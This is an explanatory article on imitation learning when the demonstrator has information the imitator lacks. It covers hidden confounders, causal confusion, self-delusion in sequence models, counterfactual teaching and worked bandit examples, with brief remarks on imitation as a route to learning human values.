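# Imitation learning when the demonstrator knows more than the imitator: hidden confounders and self-delusion

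## What an imitator learns when the reasons for an action are hidden

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by copying recorded behaviour. The demonstrator, or expert, is a person or program that can already do the task and performs it many times. A learning algorithm then trains an imitator on recordings of the situations and the demonstrator's actions. Engineers have trained cars, robot arms and game players this way, and a language model that learns to continue text written by people is also an imitator.

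Recordings of a demonstration seldom capture everything the demonstrator knew. A driver hears things that a camera does not record, a doctor notices how a patient walks into the room, and the author of an answer may have looked something up first. When such knowledge shaped the demonstrator's actions but is not available to the imitator, the imitator can make errors that more recordings do not fix and the usual tests do not detect.

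### Copying as prediction

A demonstration is an alternating sequence of states of the world and the demonstrator's actions. In *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025), the usual source is a person steering a robot or a simulated character by joystick, though a scripted controller can also serve. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in state s. The demonstrator follows some policy that nobody can inspect, and the aim is to find another that behaves like it.

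The simplest way is behavioural cloning, which treats the task as ordinary supervised learning. It pools all M recorded pairs of state and action, and picks the settings θ of a neural network that make the average error smallest:

(1/M) Σ ℓ(a, f(s, θ))

Here f(s, θ) is the network's output in state s, and ℓ measures how far that output is from the recorded action a. The formula does not include the demonstrator's reasons for choosing a. For a steering angle, ℓ may be the squared difference. For a choice such as whether to brake, the usual ℓ is small when the network assigns high probability to the demonstrator's choice.

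A well-known weakness of cloning, which does not depend on hidden reasons, is that a clone's mistakes change what it sees next. Once a cloned driver has drifted towards the kerb, its camera shows a view that a careful human never recorded, and it is more likely to err again. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that, in the worst case, a clone that errs with probability ε on the demonstrator's own states can incur an extra cost of T²ε over T steps. With an error probability of one in a thousand and a hundred steps, that is ten extra mistakes, compared with a tenth of a mistake if errors did not lead to more errors.

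In their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the learner first trains on the demonstrations. It then acts for itself, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action she would have taken. The learner retrains on the old and new data together, and the cycle repeats. If the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes with little added loss, the learner's extra loss grows in proportion to T instead of T². Training on situations the imitator itself brings about is called on-policy, while training only on the demonstrator's recordings is called off-policy. DAgger requires an expert who is available during training and can say what she would do while someone else is in control, for example when the learner is driving a car.

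### The siren

DAgger fills in situations missing from the demonstrations, but it doesn't give the imitator information that only the expert has in each situation. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) note in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* that imitation methods have traditionally assumed that the expert and imitator have the same sensory inputs. A simple example is enough to show what happens without that assumption.

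Suppose a driver takes a thousand similar corners and brakes at a hundred of them, each time because she hears a siren. The car records video but no sound, and the ambulance is always out of view, so a clone trained on these recordings cannot distinguish the hundred corners from the other nine hundred. The policy that minimises its error brakes with probability 0.1 at every corner. This matches how often she brakes, but it is useless for driving because the clone's braking is unrelated to the sirens. If a siren sounds at a hundred of the next thousand corners, the clone will brake at about ten of them, miss the other ninety, and brake unnecessarily at about ninety quiet ones.

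The imitator's designers might try making it always take the more probable action, which means it never brakes. It then agrees with the driver at 90% of corners, up from 82% when it braked at random, but it drives worse because it never brakes for a siren.

More data of the same kind does not help. The clone's estimate of 0.1 for the probability of braking was already correct, so a million corners would only make it more precise, and a larger network would learn the same probability. Even DAgger fails here. If the driver sits in the car and labels the corners the clone reaches, she will still mark one in ten of them "brake" because of the siren, which is missing from the clone's input. The siren is privileged information, which is information that the demonstrator has but the imitator will not have when it acts. The resulting difference in performance is part of what researchers call the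 imitation gap.

An imitator without a microphone can still do as well as the driver if it can work out what it would have heard from the rest of its input. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example similar to the siren, in which a human driver responds to car horns and the imitator has only cameras. Three variables describe the traffic ahead, behind and to the side, each 0 or 1 with equal chance. The horn sounds when their sum is odd, and the right action is simply to respond to the horn. An imitator that sees all three variables can work out whether the horn is sounding, and it scores 1, the same as the driver. Without the side camera, the two possible actions are equally likely to be right whatever the imitator sees ahead and behind, so every policy scores 0.5. The imitator in the siren example also can't reconstruct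 the missing fact from its other input.

### Seeing an action and setting it

Researchers draw these failures as causal diagrams, in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from each cause to each of its effects. In the siren example, arrows run from "ambulance nearby" to both "driver brakes" and "something crosses the junction". A confounder is a common cause of two variables. A hidden confounder is one that is missing from the imitator's data and affects both the demonstrator's actions and something else that matters, here the danger at the junction.

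The diagram distinguishes conditioning on an action from intervening on it. Suppose a deaf passenger who knows the driver's habits sees her brake and concludes that an ambulance is near. He is conditioning on her braking, which is evidence about its cause, so his probability for an ambulance rises from 0.1 to 1. If he pulls the handbrake himself instead, the car slows just the same, but his probability stays at 0.1. This is an intervention, written do(brake). Someone sets the action from outside, so it carries no evidence about its usual causes.

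To represent an intervention on the diagram, we erase the arrows that lead into the action and leave everything else unchanged. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with Judea Pearl's textbook example of a lawn sprinkler whose running time depends on the season. Someone who sees the sprinkler on can infer something about the season, and so about rain, but someone who turns it on by hand learns nothing about either. The calculation for the intervention therefore drops the term for how the season affects the sprinkler. We have to know the diagram to do this. The paper shows that a diagram with some arrows reversed can fit the recorded probabilities equally well, so we can't work out which arrows to erase from the probabilities alone.

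An imitator's own actions are interventions in this sense. The clone brakes because of a random draw inside it, so the causal graph no longer has an arrow from the ambulance to the braking.

### Four failures that look alike

The siren is one of several reasons why a clone that predicts well may act badly, and the literature has sometimes conflated them. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) lists four that can affect the same car at once, but that earlier work had mostly studied one at a time.

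The driver may have known something that is missing from the clone's input, as with the siren. A designer can then add the missing fact, have the clone infer it from the rest of the input, or accept a limit on how well the clone can imitate the driver.

Alternatively, noise that neither the driver nor the clone could observe may have disturbed the recordings. For example, if gusts of wind push the car about, the clone learns their effects as if the driver had intended them.

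An imitator can also fail when it sees everything it needs but relies on an easier clue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a camera that shows both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The pedestrian who made the driver brake is in the picture, but the light is a simpler clue, and an imitator can get a low error by braking when the light is on. This fails on the road, where the light comes on only if the imitator itself brakes. The same network drives well when it is trained with the dashboard covered.

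De Haan and colleagues treat the previous state and action as a confounder in this case. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, object that nothing is hidden, because the recordings contain every variable involved. With unlimited data covering every situation, and a network able to represent the driver's policy, plain cloning would find the right answer. They attribute the failure to limited data or a limited model, made worse when the clone's own actions change its inputs. They agree that with a truly hidden confounder, performance stays poor even with infinite data. Their objection looks right as a matter of definition, and it helps identify which failures more data can fix. Recordings in which the driver brakes but the light stays off, say because the bulb has failed, would correct the shortcut, whereas silent videos can't solve the siren problem,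 however many are collected.

Finally, a clone that remembers its recent actions may misinterpret them. Suppose it brakes once by chance. In the recordings, drivers braked at such a corner only when there was a siren, so the clone continues as a driver would with an ambulance approaching, and perhaps pulls over. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion: the model conditions on an action that it should have treated as an intervention. Self-delusion requires a hidden fact, so it often accompanies the first kind of failure, but it is a separate error.

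A system can have several of these problems at once, and fixing only some of them may not help. Shao and colleagues built a simple simulation of an airline whose pricing experts know the seasonal demand, which is missing from the data. Fluctuating operating costs, which the experts don't know, also disturb the recorded prices. A clone given past prices should be able to infer the season, but in their tests it did no better than a clone without them. Both earned about as much as random pricing because neither corrected for the noise from operating costs. A method that corrected for the noise but ignored the season did better, though not nearly as well as one that handled both.

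### Why the usual test does not help

The standard check on a trained model is to keep some recordings out of training and measure its error on those. For an imitator, this only tests how well it predicts the demonstrator's own runs, so it misses all four failures. The held-out videos also have no sound, so a clone that brakes at a random tenth of corners scores as well as any policy without a microphone can. The remaining error looks like ordinary human variation unless somebody already suspects a siren. The held-out recordings contain the same gusts, so copying them lowers the error. The dashboard light still comes on with the brake, so a clone that relies on the light still predicts well. Every past action in a recording was the demonstrator's, so treating it as evidence of what the demonstrator knew is correct until the clone starts to act for itself.

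An imitator that relies on the shortcut can predict the demonstrator's actions more accurately yet perform worse. De Haan and colleagues trained two imitators on the video game Pong, one of which saw its previous action printed on the screen. That imitator predicted held-out moves better than the other but played worse.

Prediction error can be a poor guide to an imitator's driving even when hidden information is not the issue. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found that two models with identical prediction error could drive very differently in simulation. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) used longer routes and more measures of driving, and found an even weaker link between prediction error and driving performance. Giving more weight to errors where the model was uncertain strengthened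 the link. That correction would probably also miss the siren clone's error, because after enough corners the clone is fully confident in its 0.1.

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compares policies' error on held-out demonstrations with their success in 930 runs on a cheap, real robot arm that had to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 runs. Usually the arm never left its rest position, a failure that held-out demonstrations cannot contain because the demonstrator always moved. The mismatch between error and success arose partly because the policies were scored over different lengths of time. But two policies scored over the same length, with almost equal errors, succeeded in 38% and 73% of runs. A study of a chess-playing robot, *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), reports a similar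 result in simulation, where models with errors between 22 and 24 millimetres had success rates from 8% to 48%.

In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies on thousands of hours of demonstrations and found that lower error in predicting held-out actions correlated with greater success in the real world. They use this error to choose between minor design options, but say it cannot reliably predict success rates or reveal how a policy fails. The second limitation is the one that matters when the demonstrator's reasons are hidden from the imitator.

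### Copying people instead of specifying what they value

Much of the appeal of imitation is that nobody has to define success. Kumor and colleagues ask what exactly goes into being a good driver, a question nobody has to answer if the system can copy good drivers. Ortega and colleagues describe a similar hope, that a model of many demonstrations could act as a general, adaptive agent without maximising reward, and conclude that it fails without further assumptions. In AI safety, the hope is more ambitious. Any written statement of human values will leave something out, and a capable system that pursues the statement may do harm in ways it doesn't cover. The proposal is therefore to train the system to do what a decent and careful person would do, with the expectation that it will learn the values along with the behaviour.

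Imitation passes on a person's values only if the system can tell when the person would act on them. The driver's concern for other people determines which corners she brakes at, but the clone has copied only how many. Imitation can still carry values, since the same training on the same driver would have produced a car that stops for ambulances if the clone had had a microphone. But anyone proposing to teach values this way has to specify what the people knew when they acted and how much of that information the imitator will receive. Otherwise, the system may be cautious as often as a careful person, but at moments that have nothing to do with danger.

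## How a model mistakes its own choice for evidence: the two-box game

Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind show how self-delusion arises in a game with a single move. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability for each arrangement. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of many games, which list the box she opened and what she found in it, but not what she knew beforehand. In these records, she opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

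### The prize and the frog

Suppose first that the model only watches. Let θ stand for the box with the prize, a for the box that someone opens, and o for its contents. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. When she opens box 1, Bayes' rule updates the probability that the prize is there:

P(θ=1 | a=1) = P(a=1 | θ=1) P(θ=1) / [P(a=1 | θ=1) P(θ=1) + P(a=1 | θ=2) P(θ=2)]

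= (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

To predict what is in the box, the model averages over the two arrangements, using these updated probabilities as weights:

P(prize | a=1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

The prediction is correct. If the prize had been in box 2, she would have opened box 2.

Now the model plays in her place. It has no information about what is in the boxes, so it reproduces her overall frequencies by picking a box at random, say box 1. If the program adds this choice to the history as though she had made it, the calculation above is unchanged and the model predicts the prize with certainty. It would make the same prediction if it had picked box 2, but it will find the frog in half of its games.

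The mistake is in the term P(a | θ), the probability that the expert opens box a when the prize is in box θ. She did not make this choice. A random draw made it, and the draw had the same probability, q, wherever the prize was. Putting q in place of P(a | θ) gives

P(θ=1 | do(a=1)) = (q × 1/2) / (q × 1/2 + q × 1/2) = 1/2

P(prize | do(a=1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

which is the right answer for someone who has opened a box blindly.

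Once the box is open, its contents are real evidence, and both calculations use them. With ∝ for "is proportional to", the updated probabilities are

conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The intervention removes only the factor P(a | θ). Suppose the model opens box 1 and finds the frog. Under the intervening formula, the prize must be in box 2. The conditioning formula has no answer because it gives both arrangements a probability of zero. If the prize were in box 2, the expert would not have opened box 1, and if the prize were in box 1, the frog would not be there.

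Dropping the factor is correct only if the diagram is correct. Ortega and colleagues point out that the model's certainty would be justified if the choice came first and determined where the prize was. For example, a stagehand might wait for a player to choose a box and then slip the prize into it. The records would look the same, with each box opened half the time and a prize found every time, but anyone who opened a box would win. The records therefore aren't enough to determine whether the model is deluded.

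### From one choice to many

In the two-box game the false certainty does no damage, since the game is over. In a longer task it affects the next action. The rule that Ortega and colleagues derive for a sequence is to draw each new action from

P(A | do(past actions), observations)

To compute this, the program averages the expert's action probabilities over the possible values of θ, weighting each value by its current probability. Only observations change these weights. The model's past actions still matter, because what the frog implies about θ depends on which box was opened, but the model's choice of that box is not treated as evidence about θ.

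The program can draw one value of θ at random according to the current weights and act as the expert would if that value were true. This gives each action the same probability as working out the whole average would. The procedure is nearly the same as Thompson sampling, an old method for choosing among options with unknown payoffs, which draws one hypothesis in proportion to its probability and acts on it. Unlikely hypotheses still come up now and then, so the method keeps exploring, but it explores less as outcomes accumulate. The only difference is that Thompson sampling takes the best action under the hypothesis it has drawn, while an imitator takes the expert's action, including any mistakes she tends to make.

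The idea is older than the two-box game. *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (Ortega and Braun, 2009) considers a designer who has a set of possible environments and a good controller for each, but does not know which environment the machine will face. If the machine only had to predict, the best solution would be a Bayesian mixture of the controllers, reweighted after each new symbol. The paper shows that this mixture fails once the machine produces some of the symbols itself.

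Their illustration is a statistician who fits a model to some data and then uses it to simulate another data point. She would never treat that point as observed data, since it only reflects what her model already contained. But suppose the simulated point is sent to the source of the data, and the source's next value depends on it. Now she needs the simulated point to interpret that value. She can condition the probability of the new value on the simulated point, while leaving out the probability of having generated the simulated point itself.

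Ortega and Braun call the resulting procedure the Bayesian control rule. Their longer treatment, *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2008), derives it by finding the controller that stays closest on average to the right specialist, and proves that under two conditions it ends up acting as that specialist would. The first condition limits how much the evidence can vary between runs under the same policy. The second requires that hypotheses which look alike under the right controller also recommend the same actions. Otherwise, the rule may go on mixing incompatible policies. For example, suppose two hypotheses about a maze agree on its left half and differ on its right half, and the controller for each stays in the left half but moves differently there. No observation will ever favour one hypothesis over the other, so the rule may never settle on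 one controller.

They tested the rule on simulated slot machines with ten levers, averaging the results over 1,000 runs of 1,000 pulls each. In the long run, the rule did about as well as Gittins indices, a method that plans its exploration in advance and needed several hours of precomputation, but Gittins indices did significantly better in the early rounds. The rule never pulls a lever just to gain information, so it can take longer than necessary to find the best one.

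The same paper says that inference from one's own actions leads to paradoxes, and cites the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 article on Newcomb's problem. In that puzzle, taking only one of two boxes is strong evidence that that box contains a fortune, although the choice can't change what is inside.

### A slot machine worked by hand

To show the effect over many rounds, Ortega and colleagues use a slot machine with five arms, a standard test problem called a multi-armed bandit. One arm pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best but pulls it with probability only 0.6, and pulls each other arm with probability 0.1. The imitator knows these probabilities and starts by giving each arm a 1/5 chance of being the best.

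Say it pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. If it conditions on the pull, it multiplies two numbers for each hypothesis, the chance that the expert would have pulled arm 3 and the chance that the pull would then have failed. If arm 3 is best, the product is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. If any one of the other four arms is best, it is 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The probability for arm 3 is therefore

0.15 / (0.15 + 4 × 0.075) = 1/3

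so the imitator is more confident in arm 3 after losing on it than before it pulled. If it treats the pull as an intervention, only the chance of failure remains:

0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) = 1/13

Looked at as odds, the expert is six times as likely to pull an arm when it is the best one, while a failure is three times as likely when it is not. Conditioning multiplies the odds on arm 3 against any other given arm by 6 and divides them by 3, so every failure doubles them. Intervening just divides them by 3. After several failures in a row on the same arm, the probability that it is the best one is:

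| Failed pulls in a row | Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 67% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 89% | 0.1% |

The figures in the conditioning column are correct for someone watching the expert. If she pulls arm 3 five times in a row and loses every time, she very likely has a reason to persist. The imitator has no such reason, and it pulled the arm a second time partly because it had already pulled it once.

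A win is also misleading. It multiplies the odds for an arm by 18 under conditioning but by 3 under intervention, so a single win raises the arm's probability to 82% instead of 43%. With these numbers, pulling an arm makes a conditioning imitator more confident in that arm whether it wins or loses.

Ortega and colleagues print six runs of twenty pulls, three with conditioning and three with intervening, in which arm 1 is the best arm. In one conditioning run, the imitator pulls arm 3 nineteen times and never tries arm 1. In another, it settles on arm 2. In the third, it alternates between arms 2 and 1 for a few rounds and then stays on arm 1, which happens to be right. In the intervening runs, the imitator switches arms more at first and ends up mostly on arm 1. Over the last ten rounds, the imitator pulls arm 1 all ten times in one conditioning run and never in the other two, compared with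 9, 8 and 8 times in the intervening runs.

These runs repeat the same arm more often than the stated probabilities predict. The expert pulls the best arm only 60% of the time, so even an imitator certain that arm 3 was best would pull it eighteen times in a row, as in the first run, at most about once in ten thousand tries. The runs therefore show the direction of the error but are a poor guide to its size.

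Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, give better evidence from the same slot machine. They trained a recurrent neural network, which has a memory of earlier rounds, to clone the expert over episodes of 100 pulls. They generated new demonstrations for every training step, so a shortage of data can't explain the result. The network's choices closely matched those of the conditioning formula. This worked well on the expert's own games, but when the network played for itself, it found the best arm far less often than she did. It had learned to use Bayes' rule and to treat its own pulls as hers, without being programmed to, because that is the best way to predict the recordings. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) describes clones that, in a related bandit, repeat their first arm indefinitely when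 the feedback is noisy enough.

### When the delusion does no harm

The size of the error depends on whether the expert's choices or the outcomes give more information about the hidden fact. At one extreme, the observations reveal the fact immediately. If the boxes had labels, the model would know where the prize was before it acted. Its own choice would then add no information, so conditioning and intervening would give the same predictions. Ortega and colleagues suggest that many real domains are close to this extreme, because the observations are rich enough to identify the task.

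The slot machine falls between the extremes. Suppose the best arm pays out with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.1. A failure is then nine times as likely on a bad arm, which outweighs the expert's factor of six. One failed pull therefore lowers the conditioning imitator's probability that the pulled arm is best from 1/5 to 1/7. This is the right direction, but the correct value is 1/37. The two factors cancel at a payout probability of 6/7, or about 86%.

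Making the expert more erratic also helps. If she pulled all five arms equally often, her choices would carry no information about the best arm, and conditioning on them would be harmless, though there would be little reason to imitate her. With an expert who never made a mistake, the imitator would put all its probability on whichever arm it tried first. Vuorio and colleagues varied the randomness of both the expert's choices and the machine's payouts and found this pattern throughout. The conditioning policy performed as well as the expert only when her choices were noisier than the payouts. A more skilled expert can therefore produce a worse clone, because her actions are stronger evidence about what she knew.

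### Teaching the model to ignore its own choices

The calculations so far assume that the program has a full causal model, including the hidden variable, but a neural network trained on sequences has no such model. It learns one function from histories to predictions, with no separate factor P(a | θ) that an engineer could delete. Ortega and colleagues therefore change the training so that the network learns the interventional probabilities directly.

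In each training game, the program draws a value of θ and shows it to the expert but not to the network. The network predicts what the expert will do, then samples its own action from that prediction. This sampled action takes effect and enters the network's memory. The expert then reveals what she would have done, and the network receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it had given to her action. The program discards her action, and the game continues from the network's. This is called counterfactual teaching, because the penalty depends on an action that nobody took. The network also predicts each observation and receives the same kind of penalty when the real one arrives, which is called factual teaching.

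It works because the network chooses its actions without knowing θ. If it opens with arm 3 in 2,000 training games, arm 3 is the best arm in 400 of them and fails in 100 of those. It also fails in 1,200 of the other 1,600. So arm 3 is the best arm in 100 of the 1,300 games that open with a failure on arm 3, or 1/13. Across those 1,300 games, the expert would pull arm 3 next about 14% of the time, and the network learns to do the same.

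In a comparison set of 2,000 recordings, the expert herself opened with arm 3. Arm 3 is the best arm in 1,200 of them and fails in 300 of those. In the other 800, it fails 600 times. Of the 900 recordings that begin with a failure, arm 3 is the best arm in 300, or 1/3, and the expert pulls it again in about 27%. A clone trained on the recordings learns this higher figure and applies it to games in which it made the first pull itself. Both networks receive the same input, "arm 3, no reward", but the right continuation depends on who pulled the arm.

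This procedure is close to DAgger in practice, but the reason for using it is different. DAgger's usual advantage over cloning shrinks as the learner becomes better at predicting the expert. Ortega and colleagues say that with a hidden θ, the bias remains however large the network is and however many recordings it has, so the expert's labels are necessary. As with the siren, the labels can't supply the missing fact. The network learns from them how much to conclude from its own history, which helps only if that history contains something informative, such as wins and losses.

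In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) arrived at a similar condition while working on a different problem. They trained a network to name the best action in an unfamiliar task from a sample of somebody's play. They prove that the network behaves exactly like posterior sampling, the general form of Thompson sampling, provided that whoever produced the sample had no private knowledge of the task. The best-action labels can come from a source that knows everything, as in counterfactual teaching, where an uninformed player makes the history and an informed one supplies the answers. On five-armed slot machines, the network explored about as well as algorithms designed to explore, although nobody had trained it to do so.

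They also trained a version on samples that contained extra expert play, which breaks the condition. This version did better when the test samples also came partly from experts. Its inferences from past choices were correct there because an informed player had made some of those choices.

### Why recordings are not enough

Counterfactual teaching needs an expert who can answer questions during training. Often only recordings are available, and Ortega and colleagues explain why they can't replace her. Suppose a recording begins with the expert pulling arm 3. The network predicts her action, receives its penalty, and then samples its own action, arm 5. The recording doesn't include the reward arm 5 would have given or the advice she would have offered afterwards, so the game can't continue.

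Switching to another recording that does begin with arm 5 brings back the inference that the training was meant to remove, since the expert in that game was probably pulling arm 5 because it was the best. More recordings don't help. Even a collection that contained every possible sequence would have this problem, because the expert's knowledge influenced how often each one occurs. The paper leaves learning from recordings alone as an open problem that requires assumptions about the hidden variable.

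Vuorio and colleagues found assumptions that are sufficient, at least in theory: the hidden variable stays fixed throughout each recording, and each recording is long enough that every action occurs repeatedly in every situation. The slot machine can satisfy these assumptions because the expert is erratic. In a long enough recording she pulls all five arms many times, so the recording shows which one pays best and how often she chose it. An imitator can then compare the payouts in its own game with those in each recording and copy the expert from the recordings that match, without ever having to treat its own pulls as evidence. The second assumption fails in the two-box game because the expert never opens the wrong box. The recordings therefore contain no frogs, and an imitator can't learn from them that a box might hold one.

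Their practical method requires less of the recordings but needs access to the environment. The imitator first acts without the expert and learns to infer the hidden variable from how the environment responds. It then applies this inference to the recordings and clones the expert's behaviour for each inferred value. On the slot machine, the result matched the intervening formula. They also tried three simulated control tasks, including a lunar lander whose left and right engine controls might be swapped. Only the expert knew whether they were. Plain cloning did much worse than an imitator that was given the hidden facts in training. The new method equalled DAgger in two of the tasks and came close in the third, where a simulated robot had to run to an unseen goal and often set off in the wrong direction. These are small test problems, and the hidden variable never changes during an episode.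 They note that a car would face conditions that change from one stretch of road to the next.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, go further and argue that a model needs no expert once it can train on the results of its own actions. They built a game in which a player opens a padlock by setting 15 switches. Ten settings are the same in every game and five change. The players in the training data know all fifteen and never fail, so a model trained on their games sets those five switches at random and still predicts with high confidence that the lock will open. Training the model further on its own games, with the failures marked as failures, reduced the gap between this prediction and the truth from 1.39 to 0.18, on a measure that is zero when the two agree.

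The model's accuracy at finding the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. A model trained on random play instead of expert games reached 0.05%, so nearly all the model's skill came from the expert's games. By training on its own games, the model learned that its choices were guesses. This is useful because a model that predicts failure can keep trying other settings. But further training could not reveal the five switches, which change from game to game.

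They also describe a related error in which the hidden fact is who is playing. In a small card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a first heart wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. Among players who choose at random, two thirds of the winners began with a heart, because most of those who began with a diamond chose a heart later and lost. A model that learns from these players and is then asked to act like a winner will usually open with a heart too. It could always win by playing three diamonds, but it predicts the rest of the game as if a random player were going to finish it. As before, repeatedly training the model on its own successful games removes the error in the long run.

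### One problem or two

In a footnote, Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion unrelated to the problem of observational confounding, in which a model picks up misleading correlations from its training data. A self-deluded model has learned nothing false from that data and makes mistakes only once it starts to act.

Most later authors have treated the two together anyway. Douglas and colleagues write that Zhang and colleagues described the same problem in imitation learning in 2020. A thesis on learning from confounded data, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), presents self-delusion, hidden context and noise that disturbs the expert's actions as effects of hidden variables and develops a single framework for them. Tagor and colleagues describe confounded imitation in general as a difference between the distribution that the expert's behaviour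 produces and the one that results when the imitator's policy replaces it. Self-delusion fits that description because the imitator uses the expert's distribution to interpret its own actions.

The diagram is the same in each case, but the footnote is useful because the two errors can occur separately and need different repairs. The siren clone had no memory of its own actions, so self-delusion was impossible, yet it still drove badly. On the slot machine, the payouts eventually reveal the missing fact, and an imitator that doesn't treat its own choices as evidence can learn to play as well as the expert. In the two-box game both errors are present, and correcting the delusion gives the model an accurate forecast of 1/2 but doesn't help it find the prize.

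## Why extra history can hurt: the bandit with noisy feedback

An imitator that lacks a fact can sometimes infer it from what has already happened. For example, someone driving an unfamiliar hire car learns how sharp the brakes are at the first few junctions. Engineers therefore often give an imitator a memory of recent observations and actions. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, by Gokul Swamy and colleagues, examines when this helps.

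In their setting, each episode has a hidden context, which is drawn at random at the start and stays the same until the end. Only the expert knows the context from the start, but an imitator with enough history could identify it and then act as she does. They find that an imitator trained on-policy learns to do this. A clone may never do so, however long the episode lasts, and may do worse than a clone with no memory.

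### Five arms and an unreliable signal

Their main example is a variant of the slot machine with K = 5 arms, one of which is correct. The expert pulls the correct arm with probability 1 − e, and otherwise pulls one of the other four at random. The signal after each pull is a plus for the correct arm and a minus for any other, but it is flipped with probability f. A wrong pull has no lasting consequences, and the imitator can try every arm.

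Swamy and colleagues compared two imitators over 2,000 pulls, with 100 runs for each of many combinations of e and f. Both used Bayes' rule with the true values of e and f instead of a trained network, so a shortage of data can't explain the results. The on-policy imitator treated its own past pulls as interventions, while the off-policy one conditioned on them, as a perfect clone would. With probability e, each imitator pulled an arm other than the one it had chosen, which kept it exploring.

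The on-policy imitator matched the expert everywhere except at f = 1/2, where the signal carries no information. The clone matched the expert for some combinations of e and f and failed for others, with a sharp boundary between them. Where it failed, it kept pulling whichever arm it had picked first. In one of these settings, it was right in only about one episode in five, the same as guessing, even after 2,000 pulls whose signals mostly pointed to another arm.

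### Where the clone locks in

Swamy and colleagues found the boundary by simulation. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, shows roughly where the boundary lies and why it is sharp.

Suppose the clone keeps pulling a wrong arm. The log-odds of this arm against the correct one are the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities of being correct. Each pull changes the log-odds in two ways, through the choice of arm and through the feedback. The expert would pull this arm with probability 1 − e if it were correct, and with probability e/(K − 1) if another arm were correct. The clone treats its own pull as the expert's, so each choice of this arm adds log[(K − 1)(1 − e)/e] to the log-odds.

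The signal then adds or subtracts log[(1 − f)/f]. Because the arm is wrong, it gives a minus with probability 1 − f and a false plus with probability f. On average, the log-odds therefore change with each pull by

log[(K − 1)(1 − e)/e] − (1 − 2f) log[(1 − f)/f]

If this is positive, the clone grows more confident in the wrong arm the longer it pulls it, and if it is negative, the clone eventually stops pulling that arm. Over thousands of pulls, a small change in e or f can have a large effect because it can flip the sign.

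With five arms and e = 0.2, the first term is log 16, or 2.77. At f = 0.1 the second term is 1.76, so the log-odds rise by about 1.0 per pull and the clone locks in. At f = 0.02 the second term is 3.74, so the log-odds fall by about 1.0 per pull and the clone recovers. The two terms are equal at f ≈ 0.045. Feedback that is right 90% of the time would be plenty for the on-policy imitator, but the clone can't use it.

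As on the earlier slot machine, the clone can become more confident even after a bad result. At f = 0.1, the pull multiplies the odds by 16, and a minus divides them by only 9.

The boundary depends heavily on how good the expert is:

| Expert's error rate (e) | Feedback error rate (f) above which the clone locks in |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 80% | never |

In the last row the expert pulls all five arms equally often, so her choices carry no information. The table covers f up to one half. Above that the pattern reverses, because an imitator that knows f can learn as much from a signal that is wrong 98% of the time as from one that is right 98% of the time.

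The calculation assumes that the clone keeps pulling a single arm. In the simulation it also tried other arms, and a pull of the correct arm is evidence against the false belief. Allowing for this at e = 0.2 moves the boundary from 4.5% to about 5.9%, but both examples stay on the same side of it. A clone can also escape by luck in the first few pulls, before its confidence has built up.

In the simulations, as in the table, the clone tolerated noisier feedback when the expert was more erratic. But a designer can't look up e and f for a human driver, and Swamy and colleagues worry that the clone's sensitivity to them makes failures hard to predict or guard against.

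### Why a clone keeps paying for early mistakes

The paper states two conditions for extending the result beyond slot machines. The first, identifiability, requires that for any function g(s, a, c) that scores an action a in state s using the context c, there is another function, g̃(h, a), that uses only the history h and gives the same score on average once the history is long enough. In the bandit, an imitator can track the share of pluses each arm has produced. If f is below one half and the imitator keeps trying every arm, the arm with the highest share will eventually be the correct one, but at f = 1/2 the condition fails.

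The second condition is recoverability. Let Q(s, a, c) be the expected total reward from taking action a and then letting the expert take over. The constant H is the largest possible difference between Q for some action and the average Q for the expert's choice. Roughly, H is the most reward the imitator can lose through one mistake if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the bandit, H is at most 1, because a wrong pull loses only that pull's reward. For a car that might go over a cliff, H can be as large as the reward for the whole remaining journey.

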